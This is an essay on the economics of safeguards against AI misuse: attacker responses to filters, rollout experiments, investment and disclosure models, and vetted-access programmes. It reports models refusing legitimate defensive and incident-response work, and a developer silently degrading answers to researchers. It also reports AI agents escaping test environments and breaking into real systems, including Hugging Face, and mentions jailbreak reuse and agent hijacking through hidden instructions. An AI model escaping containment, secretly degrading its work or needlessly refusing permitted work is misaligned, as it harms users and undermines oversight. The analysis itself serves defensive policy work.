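Large organisations can automate the decision to switch. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes operations that spread their requests across several providers and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Switching takes these operators almost no time or effort. A developer that counted each account separately would mistake one organisation continuing through its other accounts for many people giving up after a single ban.

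Reports like these can't show what share of banned operators came back. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure doesn't include a return rate. A developer could estimate a minimum rate from its own records by counting the blocked registrations that it can trace to banned operators, since each one is an attempt to return. OpenAI blocked new registrations when it banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia in 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

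Evidence about ordinary users is also thin. Grosse and Ebert surveyed British chatbot users only once, so their results can't show whether people become more or less persistent when refusals become more common. These users matter for the test because there are so many of them. If a stricter filter refuses a novelist's harmless requests and the novelist rephrases each one three times, the developer may mistake the retries for determined attacks.

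### Warning banners on hacked computers

Researchers have run experiments on intruders in other kinds of computer crime. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Sobesto and colleagues set up computers solely to be attacked. Only some of them displayed a warning after an intruder got in. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

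The warning made intrusions significantly shorter, but it didn't make intruders leave at once or make intrusions less frequent. If the researchers had counted only intrusions, they would have concluded that the warning did nothing. A developer that counts only attempts could make the same mistake, so it should also measure how long people spend on them.

The effect on the length of repeated intrusions was weaker for computers with a lot of bandwidth. These computers are presumably worth more to an intruder, who can use them to attack other targets. A threat of punishment may therefore have less effect on the attackers with the most to gain.

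A warning raises the intruder's estimate of the expected penalty, K, without making the computer harder to break into. The theory predicts that a penalty that grows with effort will reduce effort, and the shorter visits fit this. But the experiments don't test safeguards that lower the chance of success, which in theory could either increase or reduce effort. Also, unlike a user whom a model refuses, these intruders had already succeeded when they saw the warning.

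A developer could run a closer equivalent with few resources by keeping the filter the same for everyone and randomly choosing which refused users also see a warning that continued attempts may lead to a ban. Any difference in what the two groups do next would come from the warning rather than from a change in the chance of success.

Later experiments by the same research group looked at what intruders did once inside a system. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, recorded whether intruders entered any commands. *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017), a commentary on a further experiment, describes a design that varied both the warning and whether the intruder had administrator privileges. A developer could use a similar design to test whether a warning affects people seeking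 minor kinds of help differently from those seeking serious kinds.

### Police action against sellers of attacks

The market for denial-of-service attacks resembles the market for jailbreaks and stolen AI accounts because sellers do the technical work and customers need little skill. Denial-of-service customers typically pay $10 to $20 a month. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of police action on the denial-of-service market, using decoy machines that record attacks. They estimated the usual trend and seasonal pattern in weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. They found five, each coinciding with a known event.

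| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its market for attacks, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man linked to the seller vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the seller Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of Mirai, software used in large attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
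| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Because the researchers started from the drops, events that had no visible effect don't appear in the table. The timing of the effects still gives some idea of how long a developer needs to monitor attacks after adding a safeguard. The Webstresser seizure had no measurable effect for two weeks, and the effect then lasted only three weeks. A developer that compared the week before a new safeguard with the week after would miss an effect with that delay.

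But after the same seizure, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, which the researchers attribute to revenge on the Dutch police for leading the operation. A worldwide total would show only the net fall of 21%.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning British users who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. The slope of the trend in attacks on British targets fell from 3.2 in 2017 to about zero during the campaign, while the slope for American targets, a natural comparison group, rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Collier and colleagues believe the adverts caused the difference, since most attackers seem to choose targets in their own country. But a British court had sentenced the man linked to vDOS only days before the adverts began, so the sentence may have caused some of the early effect. Vu and colleagues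 add that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

The largest operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the sites of 48 of the biggest sellers, about half of those then operating. More than half of the 48 came back under new addresses, typically within a day. The new addresses got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had, but attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. Someone who looked only at the seized sellers would have greatly overestimated the effect, and a developer that looks only at its own model makes the same mistake. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect on attacks.

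Customers differed in how readily they looked for another seller. About 25% of the internet addresses that visited one seized site also visited another. Some of the other 75% may have moved to a seller the police hadn't seized, which the researchers' logs wouldn't show. Earlier operations had mainly helped the sellers that survived. After the FBI closed two of the three major sellers in December 2018, the third ended up with about 60% of the market. In 2022 and 2023, however, the two major survivors stayed about the same size, according to *Taking Down Booters*, an account on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

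These results probably apply best to action against people who sell jailbreaks or banned accounts. They are weaker evidence about filters, because a seizure takes away a customer's supplier, while an attacker blocked by a filter can try again a minute later. Many of the customers were also young and unskilled, so I expect a state-backed group to give up less easily.

### A rollout test

A developer can learn much more by introducing a safeguard in stages. For example, it could randomly divide accounts into four groups and give each group the new filter on a different date. The groups still using the old filter show what would have happened without the new one. A new model or a news story about jailbreaks affects every group at once, so comparing the groups removes most of its influence. The police studies suggest running each comparison for at least ten weeks, since some effects start late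 and many fade.

Rolling the filter out by region is simpler but easier for attackers to avoid. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that OpenAI found Russian users hiding their location with VPNs, services that make a connection appear to come from another country. Suppose two regions have 1,000 attackers each and the developer introduces the filter only in the first. If 100 attackers there quit and 200 use VPNs to appear in the second region, the developer sees 700 attackers in the first and 1,200 in the second. That difference would suggest the filter stopped 500 people, although only 100 quit.

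Attackers with several accounts cause the same problem in a rollout by account, because they can find out which of their accounts has the weaker filter. The developer should therefore put accounts that share a payment method, device or pattern of use in the same group. To check whether blocked attackers are still moving to accounts without the stronger filter, it can give that filter to 10% of accounts in some regions and 50% in others. If they are, the average number of attacks from each account without the filter will be higher in the 50% regions.

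One fixed detector should also score every group's requests without blocking any. If the new filter did the counting, the developer couldn't separate a change in attacks from a change in detection. People should check samples of both high-scoring and low-scoring requests to estimate the detector's mistakes. The developer can handle automated retries as Vu and colleagues handled repeat visits, by treating everything from one source as a single session until there is a 30-minute gap.

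The test should also include a kind of misuse that the new filter doesn't cover. Suppose the filter targets phishing, the comparison area is malicious software, and the developer finds the following attempts per 10,000 accounts.

| Group and area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New filter, phishing | 100 | 90 |
| Old filter, phishing | 100 | 120 |
| New filter, malicious software | 50 | 60 |
| Old filter, malicious software | 50 | 60 |

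Phishing attempts under the new filter fell from 100 to 90, but without it they would probably have risen to 120, so the filter reduced them by 25%. Attempts to get malicious software rose equally in both groups, which suggests general growth. If those attempts had risen to 75 in the group with the new filter, attackers would probably have switched half of the 30 missing phishing attempts to malicious software. A second comparison area that phishers have no use for would help separate such switching from other changes.

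Movement to other models is harder to see. The developer could ask competitors to report their counts for the same weeks, and track the prices of jailbreaks and stolen accounts. If misuse elsewhere rises after each of the four start dates, the pattern is probably not a coincidence. But if 1,000 attempts spread evenly across five models that each see 20,000, each count rises by only 1%, which a competitor would hardly notice. Starting with a large group would make this movement easier to detect.

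Decoys are another option. Before the 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake sites that claimed to sell attacks, and Vu and colleagues recorded 7,289 visits to these directly from seized sites. A fake uncensored AI service could similarly show how many blocked attackers look for an alternative, though it would raise legal and ethical questions about entrapment.

Misuse is rare, so the groups have to be large. If 1 in 1,000 accounts attempts misuse, the developer needs about 350,000 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth. If 1 in 100,000 accounts succeeds, it needs about 35 million per group to detect the same fall in successes. Keeping linked accounts in the same group raises both numbers. Only the largest developers could measure successes this way, and smaller ones would have to rely on attempts.

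The test also leaves some accounts under the old filter for months. That would be hard to defend if the developer had found a jailbreak for biological weapons and could fix it immediately. It is easier to justify if the developer would phase in the change anyway, or if the change might annoy ordinary users without stopping many attackers.

### What would count against each hypothesis

Suppose a test that holds attackers' effort fixed predicts that a new filter will cut successful attacks from 100 to 60. If they fall only to 75, and people with the filter make more attempts after each failure than similar people without it, the extra work has cancelled over a third of the expected reduction. That is evidence against strategic substitution. If successful attacks fall to 45 and people with the filter make fewer attempts after each failure, that is evidence against strategic complementarity,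 provided that misuse hasn't risen elsewhere.

The number of successes isn't enough by itself, because the hired testers may have been more or less skilled than real attackers, which would also make the prediction wrong. The number of attempts has to support the same conclusion.

Displacement is the hardest hypothesis to reject, because the attackers could have gone somewhere the developer didn't look. Flat counts on other models are evidence against displacement only if the monitoring could have detected a rise. The developer should therefore work out beforehand how large a rise to expect if, for example, half of the missing attackers had moved.

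Both the ratio contest and the exponential model also predict that a slightly stronger safeguard raises the effort of attackers who usually succeed and lowers the effort of those who usually fail. The developer can group attackers by their success rate before the rollout and compare each group with similar attackers under the old filter. If those who usually succeeded cut back and those who usually failed tried harder, neither model describes this safeguard, even if total attempts changed in the predicted direction.

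No one outside OpenAI and Talos can run these checks with the figures they have published, because those figures don't show how many people are behind the blocked requests, how many of them try again, or how many banned operators return. The most useful figure to add would be the share of refused users who try again within a week, measured with the same detector before and after a safeguard change whose date is known.

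## Deciding how much to invest and what to reveal

A developer can't decide how much to spend on a safeguard just from knowing whether it raises or lowers attackers' effort. A safeguard can be worth buying even if attackers respond by trying harder, and can cost more than the harm it prevents even if it discourages them.

### What another unit of discovery saves

Majumdar and Chavan derive the developer's best level of spending in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the source of the vulnerability race described in earlier sections. The developer commits to a discovery rate m and a repair rate μ, and the attacker sees both before choosing how hard to search. The attacker gives up once the product mμ reaches the deterrence threshold θ, which is higher for attackers who gain more from a flaw or can search more easily.

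Short of that threshold, faster repair always lowers effort, while faster discovery raises it until mμ reaches a quarter of θ and lowers it after that. The attacker's chance of success is

1 − √(mμ/θ)

until it reaches zero, so it never rises with either rate.

Suppose that μ is 1 and θ is 100, as in the earlier example, that m starts at 4, and that the developer loses 400 for each unit of time that an attacker can use a flaw. A flaw stays usable for one unit of time on average, so the expected loss is 400 times the attacker's chance of success, or 400 − 40√m. Another unit of discovery therefore reduces the expected loss by about 20/√m, which is 10 at m = 4, 4 at m = 25 and 2 just before the attacker gives up. Once the attacker has given up, further discovery doesn't reduce the loss.

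How much discovery the developer should buy depends on its price. If a unit costs 10 or more, the developer does best by adding none. If it costs between 2 and 10, the developer should buy until another unit would save only what it costs, even though the attacker will stay active. If it costs 2 or less, the developer should keep buying until the attacker gives up.

| Price per unit | Best discovery rate | Attacker's effort | Chance of success | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
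|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 84 | 200 | 284 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 192 | 0 | 192 |

At a price of 4, the developer's spending makes the attacker work over 50% harder, but it is still the right choice because it cuts the total cost from 320 to 284. Full deterrence would cost 384, more than the 320 for adding nothing.

The loss of 400 is only the developer's own, and much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. If the total loss were 1,000, full deterrence would be worth buying at any price up to 5. At a price of 4, full deterrence would cost 384, while stopping at a discovery rate of 25 would cost 584 in spending and harm. A developer that counted only its own loss would still stop at 25, which gives a regulator a reason to require more.

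The price also depends on how many attacks a programme protects against. If a testing programme costs 4,000 per unit and protects against 1,000 separate attacks, the price per attack is 4. If it protected against 2,000, the price would be 2 and full deterrence would become the best choice.

### Paying for faster repair

If the developer can also buy faster repair at 12 per unit, while discovery still costs 4, the best combination is a rate of 5 for each.

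| | Discovery only | Discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 25 | 5 |
| Repair rate | 1 | 5 |
| Attacker's effort | 25 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% |
| Average time a flaw stays usable after a success | 1 | 0.2 |
| Spending | 84 | 52 |
| Expected loss | 200 | 40 |
| Total cost | 284 | 92 |

The developer spends 48 of its total of 52 on repair, even though repair costs three times as much per unit as discovery. The attacker succeeds as often under both plans, but each success does a fifth of the damage, so a developer that compared only success rates would miss the difference.

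Majumdar and Chavan show that this holds more generally. As long as the developer is adding to both the discovery and repair rates and the attacker stays active, the developer responds to cheaper repair by buying more repair and less discovery. The attacker's chance of success stays the same, but the harm falls because the developer ends each compromise sooner.

The result depends on harm building up over time, as when a criminal uses a jailbreak every day. If a single answer does all the damage, repair can't reduce the harm from that attack, so the developer has to prevent the first success. The model's numbers are also illustrative. Majumdar and Chavan didn't fit them to data on real attacks, so the model is more useful for comparing plans than for setting a budget.

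### The price of deterrence

In the discovery example, each extra unit saves less than the one before, so a developer with a small budget can sensibly buy a little protection. That isn't true of every safeguard. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) studies a defender whose spending lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, and an attacker who decides in advance how many attempts to make. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that reduces the attacker's optimal number of attempts to zero the "price of deterrence".

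The model treats an attacker's attempts as independent, so n attempts that each have a 1-in-n chance of success have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. As safeguard strength varies, the number of attempts the attacker plans peaks at about 37% of V/c, where V is the gain from success and c is the cost per attempt. Someone who would gain $100,000 from success and pays $10,000 per attempt therefore never plans more than about four attempts.

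In one of their examples, the attacker has these costs and gains, and the defender also stands to lose $100,000. Each $10,000 of protection multiplies an attempt's chance of success by its starting value. A starting chance of 50% falls to 25% and then to 12.5%, while a starting chance of 80% falls only to 64% and then to 51%. The next table shows the defender's total cost, including expected losses, at three levels of spending.

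| Starting chance per attempt | Spend nothing | Pay half the price of deterrence | Pay the full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $86,000 | $71,000 | $24,000 |
| 79% | $94,000 | $114,000 | $90,000 |
| 80% | $94,000 | $117,000 | $95,000 |

At 79% the defender does best by paying for full deterrence, and at 80% by spending nothing. In both cases, paying half is the worst of the three choices. At 79%, the first half of the money lowers the attacker's overall chance of success only from 94% to 69%, because the attacker makes up for much of the early spending with extra attempts. The second half lowers it to zero.

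Ebel and Mitra found that the defender's best choice is always either to pay for full deterrence, to spend part of its price or to spend nothing, and that a small change in the starting chance can change which is best. They compare this with the economists Gordon and Loeb's well-known rule that a company should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss from a breach. That rule assumes that attackers don't respond to protection. In the 79% case, a defender who expects them to respond should spend almost 90% of the loss.

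A developer considering a modest improvement to a weak filter should therefore check whether it can afford further improvements. The jump is probably less abrupt in practice, because a model faces many attackers who value success differently. Some quit after each improvement, so partial spending achieves more than it would against a single attacker.

### When attempts do harm themselves

In these models, an attempt harms the developer only if it succeeds, so the number of attempts is a poor target. In the discovery example, the developer could reduce the attacker's effort from 16 to 9 by cutting its own discovery rate from 4 to 1, but only because the attacker would then succeed 90% of the time. The developer should aim to reduce the sum of expected harm and the cost of the safeguards.

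Attackers' extra effort can do harm even when their attacks fail. People who spend longer attacking a model get better at it, and they take that skill to the next model. They may also find a jailbreak that the target's safeguards block but another model's don't. Reusing a jailbreak on another model can take little work, as FAR.AI showed when it used a public one against a newer DeepSeek model.

Attempts also use up reviewers' time. Suppose a developer's staff can read 200 flagged conversations a day, and a stronger filter provokes enough extra attempts to raise the number flagged from 160 to 250. Fifty conversations a day then go unread, including some by attackers who haven't changed what they do, so reviewers may miss misuse they would have caught before.

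A developer can include such costs by adding an amount for each unit of effort. The next table shows this for the discovery example, with 4 added per unit.

| Harm per unit of effort | Total cost with no added discovery | Total cost at a rate of 25 | Total cost of full deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 284 | 384 |
| 3 | 368 | 359 | 384 |
| 5 | 400 | 409 | 384 |

Partial protection is best when attackers' effort itself causes no harm or a moderate amount. When the harm is 5 per unit of effort, full deterrence is best and partial protection is the worst of the three options, because it provokes the most effort.

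Some attempts help the developer. Each attempt gives the developer another chance to identify the attacker through monitoring, and a failed attack can become training data for the filters. If these benefits exceed the harm, the developer should subtract, rather than add, an amount for each unit of the attacker's effort.

### What attackers can see

The attacker in Majumdar and Chavan's model sees the developer's safeguards before choosing how much effort to put in. Suppose instead that the attacker never learns the safeguards have improved and keeps working as if the discovery rate were still 4.

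| Price per unit | Attacker sees the improvement | Best discovery rate | Attacker's effort | Chance of success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 25 | 25 | 50% | 284 |
| 4 | No | 24 | 16 | 40% | 240 |
| 1 | Yes | 100 | 0 | 0% | 96 |
| 1 | No | 64 | 16 | 20% | 140 |

At a price of 4, secrecy leaves the developer 44 better off, because an attacker who knew about the improvement would work harder. At a price of 1, secrecy leaves the developer 44 worse off, because an attacker who knew would give up. A developer therefore gains by hiding improvements that would make attackers work harder and revealing those that would discourage them. The gain from hiding may not last, since attackers notice when they start to fail more often.

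Deterrence also requires attackers to believe that the safeguards will stay in place. Once a developer has deterred everyone, its programme catches nobody, and it could save money by quietly cutting the programme. If attackers expected such cuts, the two sides in the example would settle at a discovery rate of 44 when the price is 2. The attacker would win a third of the time, and the total cost would be 214 instead of 192. Dixit's favourite gains by committing first for the same reason. Regular outside audits could make the commitment more credible, because attackers would find out if the developer cut the programme.

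Hidden detection differs because attackers can know that it exists without knowing where it is. Suppose a developer can closely review a quarter of its accounts, an attacker it catches loses $4,000, and an attack is otherwise worth $800. If attackers can recognise the accounts under review, they use others. If they know only that the developer reviews a quarter of accounts, each faces an expected penalty of $1,000 and stays away. The review then also prevents misuse of the accounts it doesn't cover, much as hidden car trackers protected cars that had none. If attackers have never heard of the review, they all attack and the developer catches a quarter of them.

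This is a reason to publish how often the developer catches people while keeping its methods secret. Publishing the rate helps only if it is higher than attackers assume, which may tempt a developer to exaggerate. Ebel and Mitra note that false estimates of gains and losses could push an opponent into bad decisions. An attacker can check a false claim about a filter by trying to get past it. A false claim about monitoring is harder to check, but if attackers discovered it was false, they would have less reason to believe the developer's true claims.

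Announcing a repair can also help. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique that had prompted the US export controls. Anyone thinking of learning or buying that technique could see that it would probably fail. Anthropic could announce this without explaining how the filter recognised the technique.

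### Hiding a refusal

A developer can also hide its intervention in a particular request by deliberately weakening the answer instead of refusing. The attacker may not realise that anything is wrong, whereas after a refusal they would know at once that the attempt had failed and could try something else or move to another model.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and one in ten gets a full answer. If failures are obvious, a success costs $10 on average. If the attacker has to spend another $9 checking each answer, a success costs $100. The higher cost can deter attackers who know the model may weaken its answers, while those who don't know may waste time on a project that can't work.

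When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it weakened the model's answers to requests aimed at developing leading language models and did not tell users. It reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. Hidden safeguards can be narrower, the company said, which let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and began visibly passing these requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology.

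According to documentation that Willison quotes, the company had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those figures understate the harm to honest users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that an AI researcher could never know whether the policy had affected a given request. Researchers whose answers were all normal therefore had the same reason to check them as those whose answers weren't. Critics told Fortune (2026) that people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them that it won't.

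Hidden monitoring avoids most of this drawback because it doesn't change the model's answers. A developer can refuse openly and keep secret how it detects people who keep trying. The refusals still show attackers roughly which requests the filter blocks, so the filter has to withstand probing.

### The cost of refusing the wrong people

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To find out what it had done, staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

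Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models that had escaped from a test. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no delay. An organisation with less expertise might have lost far more time. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

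Mistaken refusals of this kind were common in older models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, if answers too vague to use are counted as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack.

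The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. An attacker can make the same statement just as easily, so it is weak evidence of permission. Verifying defenders' identities in advance would give the developer better evidence and let it relax the filter for verified defenders only.

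The cost of a safeguard should include refusals like these. Suppose discovery costs the developer 2 per unit, as in the last row of the first table, but each unit also leads to stricter filters that cost legitimate users another 2. The full cost is then 4 per unit, and the best discovery rate is 25, at a total cost of 284. A developer that ignored the cost to users would choose full deterrence and count a total cost of 192, but the true total would be 384, compared with 320 for adding nothing.

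A developer can judge a filter by comparing the harm from its mistaken refusals with the harm from the attacks it prevents. If a stricter setting refuses 1,000 more harmless requests for each attack it prevents, and each refusal costs a user $2 in lost time, the setting is worthwhile only if that attack would have done more than $2,000 of harm. An attack with a biological weapon would do far more harm than that, while many phishing messages would do less. An attack that moves to another model shouldn't count as fully prevented. The average cost of a refusal can mislead, because refusing someone who is dealing with a break-in may cost thousands of times as much as interrupting a novelist.

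A developer can often reduce mistaken refusals by narrowing what it blocks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology, which has both harmless and dangerous uses. If the newly allowed requests are worth little to attackers, the change helps biologists without giving attackers much more reason to try.

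Later updates can undo such improvements. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers keep two growing sets of test cases, one of known attacks and one of harmless requests, and release a new version of a filter only if it blocks all the attacks and none of the harmless requests. Testing with the attacks shows whether earlier repairs still work, and including harmless requests prevents a filter that blocks everything from passing.

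## Applying the method to six kinds of deployment

To predict what a stronger safeguard will do, a developer needs to answer five questions about the deployment. Which part of the attacker's payoff does the safeguard change? Do attackers usually succeed now? Which attackers have so little to gain that a small change would make them quit? What could they use instead? Who suffers if they succeed? The first four answers indicate whether attempts, successes and displacement will rise or fall. The fifth shows whose losses to count when deciding whether the safeguard is worth adding.

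The predictions in this section are judgements, because no developer has published a test of them. High confidence means roughly a four in five chance that the predicted direction is right, medium means about two in three, and low means slightly better than even.

### A free chatbot with anonymous accounts

Suppose anyone can open an account with just an email address. A ban then delays an attacker by a few minutes, and the developer has no name to give the police. A new filter therefore changes little except the attacker's chance of success.

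A model can be open to the public and still have strong filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable public model, is available to all users because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the original Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Security professionals can apply to have some of these safeguards relaxed, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* excludes the free plan.

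Copying a well-known jailbreak often fails, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, as FAR.AI notes in *AI Security Leaderboard*. But trying another on a free chatbot takes almost no effort. Suppose 1,000 people want prohibited help. Of these, 900 value a success at $50 and the other 100 value it at $500. Each attempt takes $1 worth of time, everyone stops after succeeding, and nobody makes more than ten attempts. The developer adds a filter that cuts the chance of success per attempt from 30% to 10%.

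| Free chatbot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People attempting | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 3,239 | 6,513 |
| Successes | 972 | 651 |

Even for the less motivated group, an attempt is still worth $5 on average and costs $1, so nobody quits. The number of attempts doubles, and the number of successes falls by a third. If people gave up after two failed attempts, the number of attempts would rise by only 12%.

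The prediction for this setting is therefore more attempts and fewer successes, with medium confidence. Attempts would fall instead if the filter were much stronger, because below a 2% chance of success per attempt, the 900 people with a $50 prize would have no reason to try. Attempts could also fall if most people concluded after a few refusals that their methods could never work.

Displacement comes mainly from people who run out of patience. The new filter raises the number of people who fail ten times in a row from 28 to 349, and the obvious next step for them is to try another free chatbot. The method gives no answer for people who attack the model for fun, because the developer doesn't know whether a harder filter makes success more rewarding for them or makes trying boring.

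Most of the harm falls on outsiders, such as the targets of fraud. The developer mainly hears complaints from users whose harmless requests it refused, so it may choose a weaker filter than the public would want.

### A paid interface with account history

Businesses and programmers usually reach a model through a programming interface that charges for each request. The charges deter few attackers. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, so a request with 1,000 tokens of each costs about five cents. The risk of losing the account is a stronger deterrent, because the attacker would also lose the use of its payment method and its record of past use.

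Suppose the same 1,000 people want to use this interface, perhaps because they need to automate their requests, and the developer adds the same filter. Each blocked attempt now has a 10% chance of leading the developer to close the account, and a replacement costs $100. Before the new filter, an attempt costs $8 on average, including the expected cost of replacing closed accounts, and a success costs $27. Afterwards, an attempt costs $10 and a success costs $100, so the 900 people who value success at $50 quit.

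| Paid interface | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People attempting | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attempts | 3,239 | 651 |
| Successes | 972 | 65 |

The filter that doubled attempts on the free chatbot cuts them by 80% in this deployment. The difference comes entirely from what an attacker loses when the developer closes an account.

Attempts and successes should both fall sharply. Confidence in this prediction is medium because it depends on the price of a replacement account. If that price fell below about $44, the 900 would stay and attempts would double, as on the chatbot. The sellers described earlier who replace banned accounts for free could bring the price that low.

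The nearest alternative may be the same developer's free chatbot. If it runs the same model behind the same filter, the 900 will move there as long as its help is worth more than $10 to them.

Account history is also useful only if the developer can read it. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved users and keeps data from them for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers are exempt. Anthropic plans to offer automated misuse monitoring for data that stays in the customer's own systems.

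### A coding or computer-using agent

An agent can do a long job by itself, which makes its help more valuable to an attacker than a single answer. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of how well a model operates a computer. A long job also gives a filter many chances to intervene.

Suppose an attacker gives an agent a job with 50 steps and the filter blocks 2% of steps. If a single block ends the job, 36% of jobs finish. Blocking 4% of steps lowers this to 13%, so the attacker needs about eight runs per success instead of three. If the agent can instead retry a blocked step, with the same chance of getting through each time, the job takes 52 tries on average instead of 51. How much the stricter filter adds to the attacker's work therefore depends on whether the agent can retry.

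Agents can also keep rephrasing refused requests overnight, long after a person would have gotten bored. These retries inflate the number of blocked actions, so the developer should also count the jobs and people behind them.

Some attackers are outsiders who hijack another person's agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it reads. Closing the account punishes the victim and doesn't make the attack any harder. Taking away the agent's access to payments or passwords works better, because it limits what a hijacker can gain. Hijackings often harm the customer, who therefore has a reason to pay for a safer agent, whereas attacks by customers harm someone else.

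A filter on individual actions will probably lead to more attempts and slightly fewer successes. Attackers will probably send some of the blocked steps to open-weight models. Confidence in this forecast is low because developers respond to blocks differently. If the first block ended the whole job and prompted a review of the account, attempts would probably fall.

The method covers only harm that an attacker chooses to pursue. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments last summer and in some cases broke into real systems while pursuing an objective. No attacker was weighing effort against gains in those cases, so the sign of the cross-partial is irrelevant to them.

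### Restricted access for vetted users

Some developers use fewer safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but only people and organisations that the company has vetted can use it. Biologists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and security teams through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

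| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on computer systems, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
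| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must also supply evidence of its testing work and confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

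OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as "an identity and trust-based framework". Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to its specialised models, and customers may not resell access or pass it on. In August, OpenAI divided the wider project, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In November, it introduced a model it had trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope researchers set (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). At first, only a small number of approved customers could use the model because of concern about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

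Vetting changes an attacker's payoff by requiring a fixed amount of effort before any attempt and by raising the expected penalty, since the developer knows whom to report. The filters are looser inside the programme, so an approved attacker would probably succeed more often than an ordinary user. The protection therefore depends on keeping attackers out and catching those who get in.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days. If each application had an independent 2% chance of fooling the reviewers, someone who applied every week for a year would have a 65% chance of being approved. In practice the chances aren't independent, because reviewers can compare a new application with earlier ones from the same person or organisation. Keeping those records makes it safe to let honest applicants try again.

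The caps on approved users limit a different risk, that an approved user will misuse the model. If one in 1,000 security professionals would do so, a team of 75 would have a 7% chance of including at least one such person, and a team of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance. An organisation that gave access to 2,000 people would have an 86% chance.

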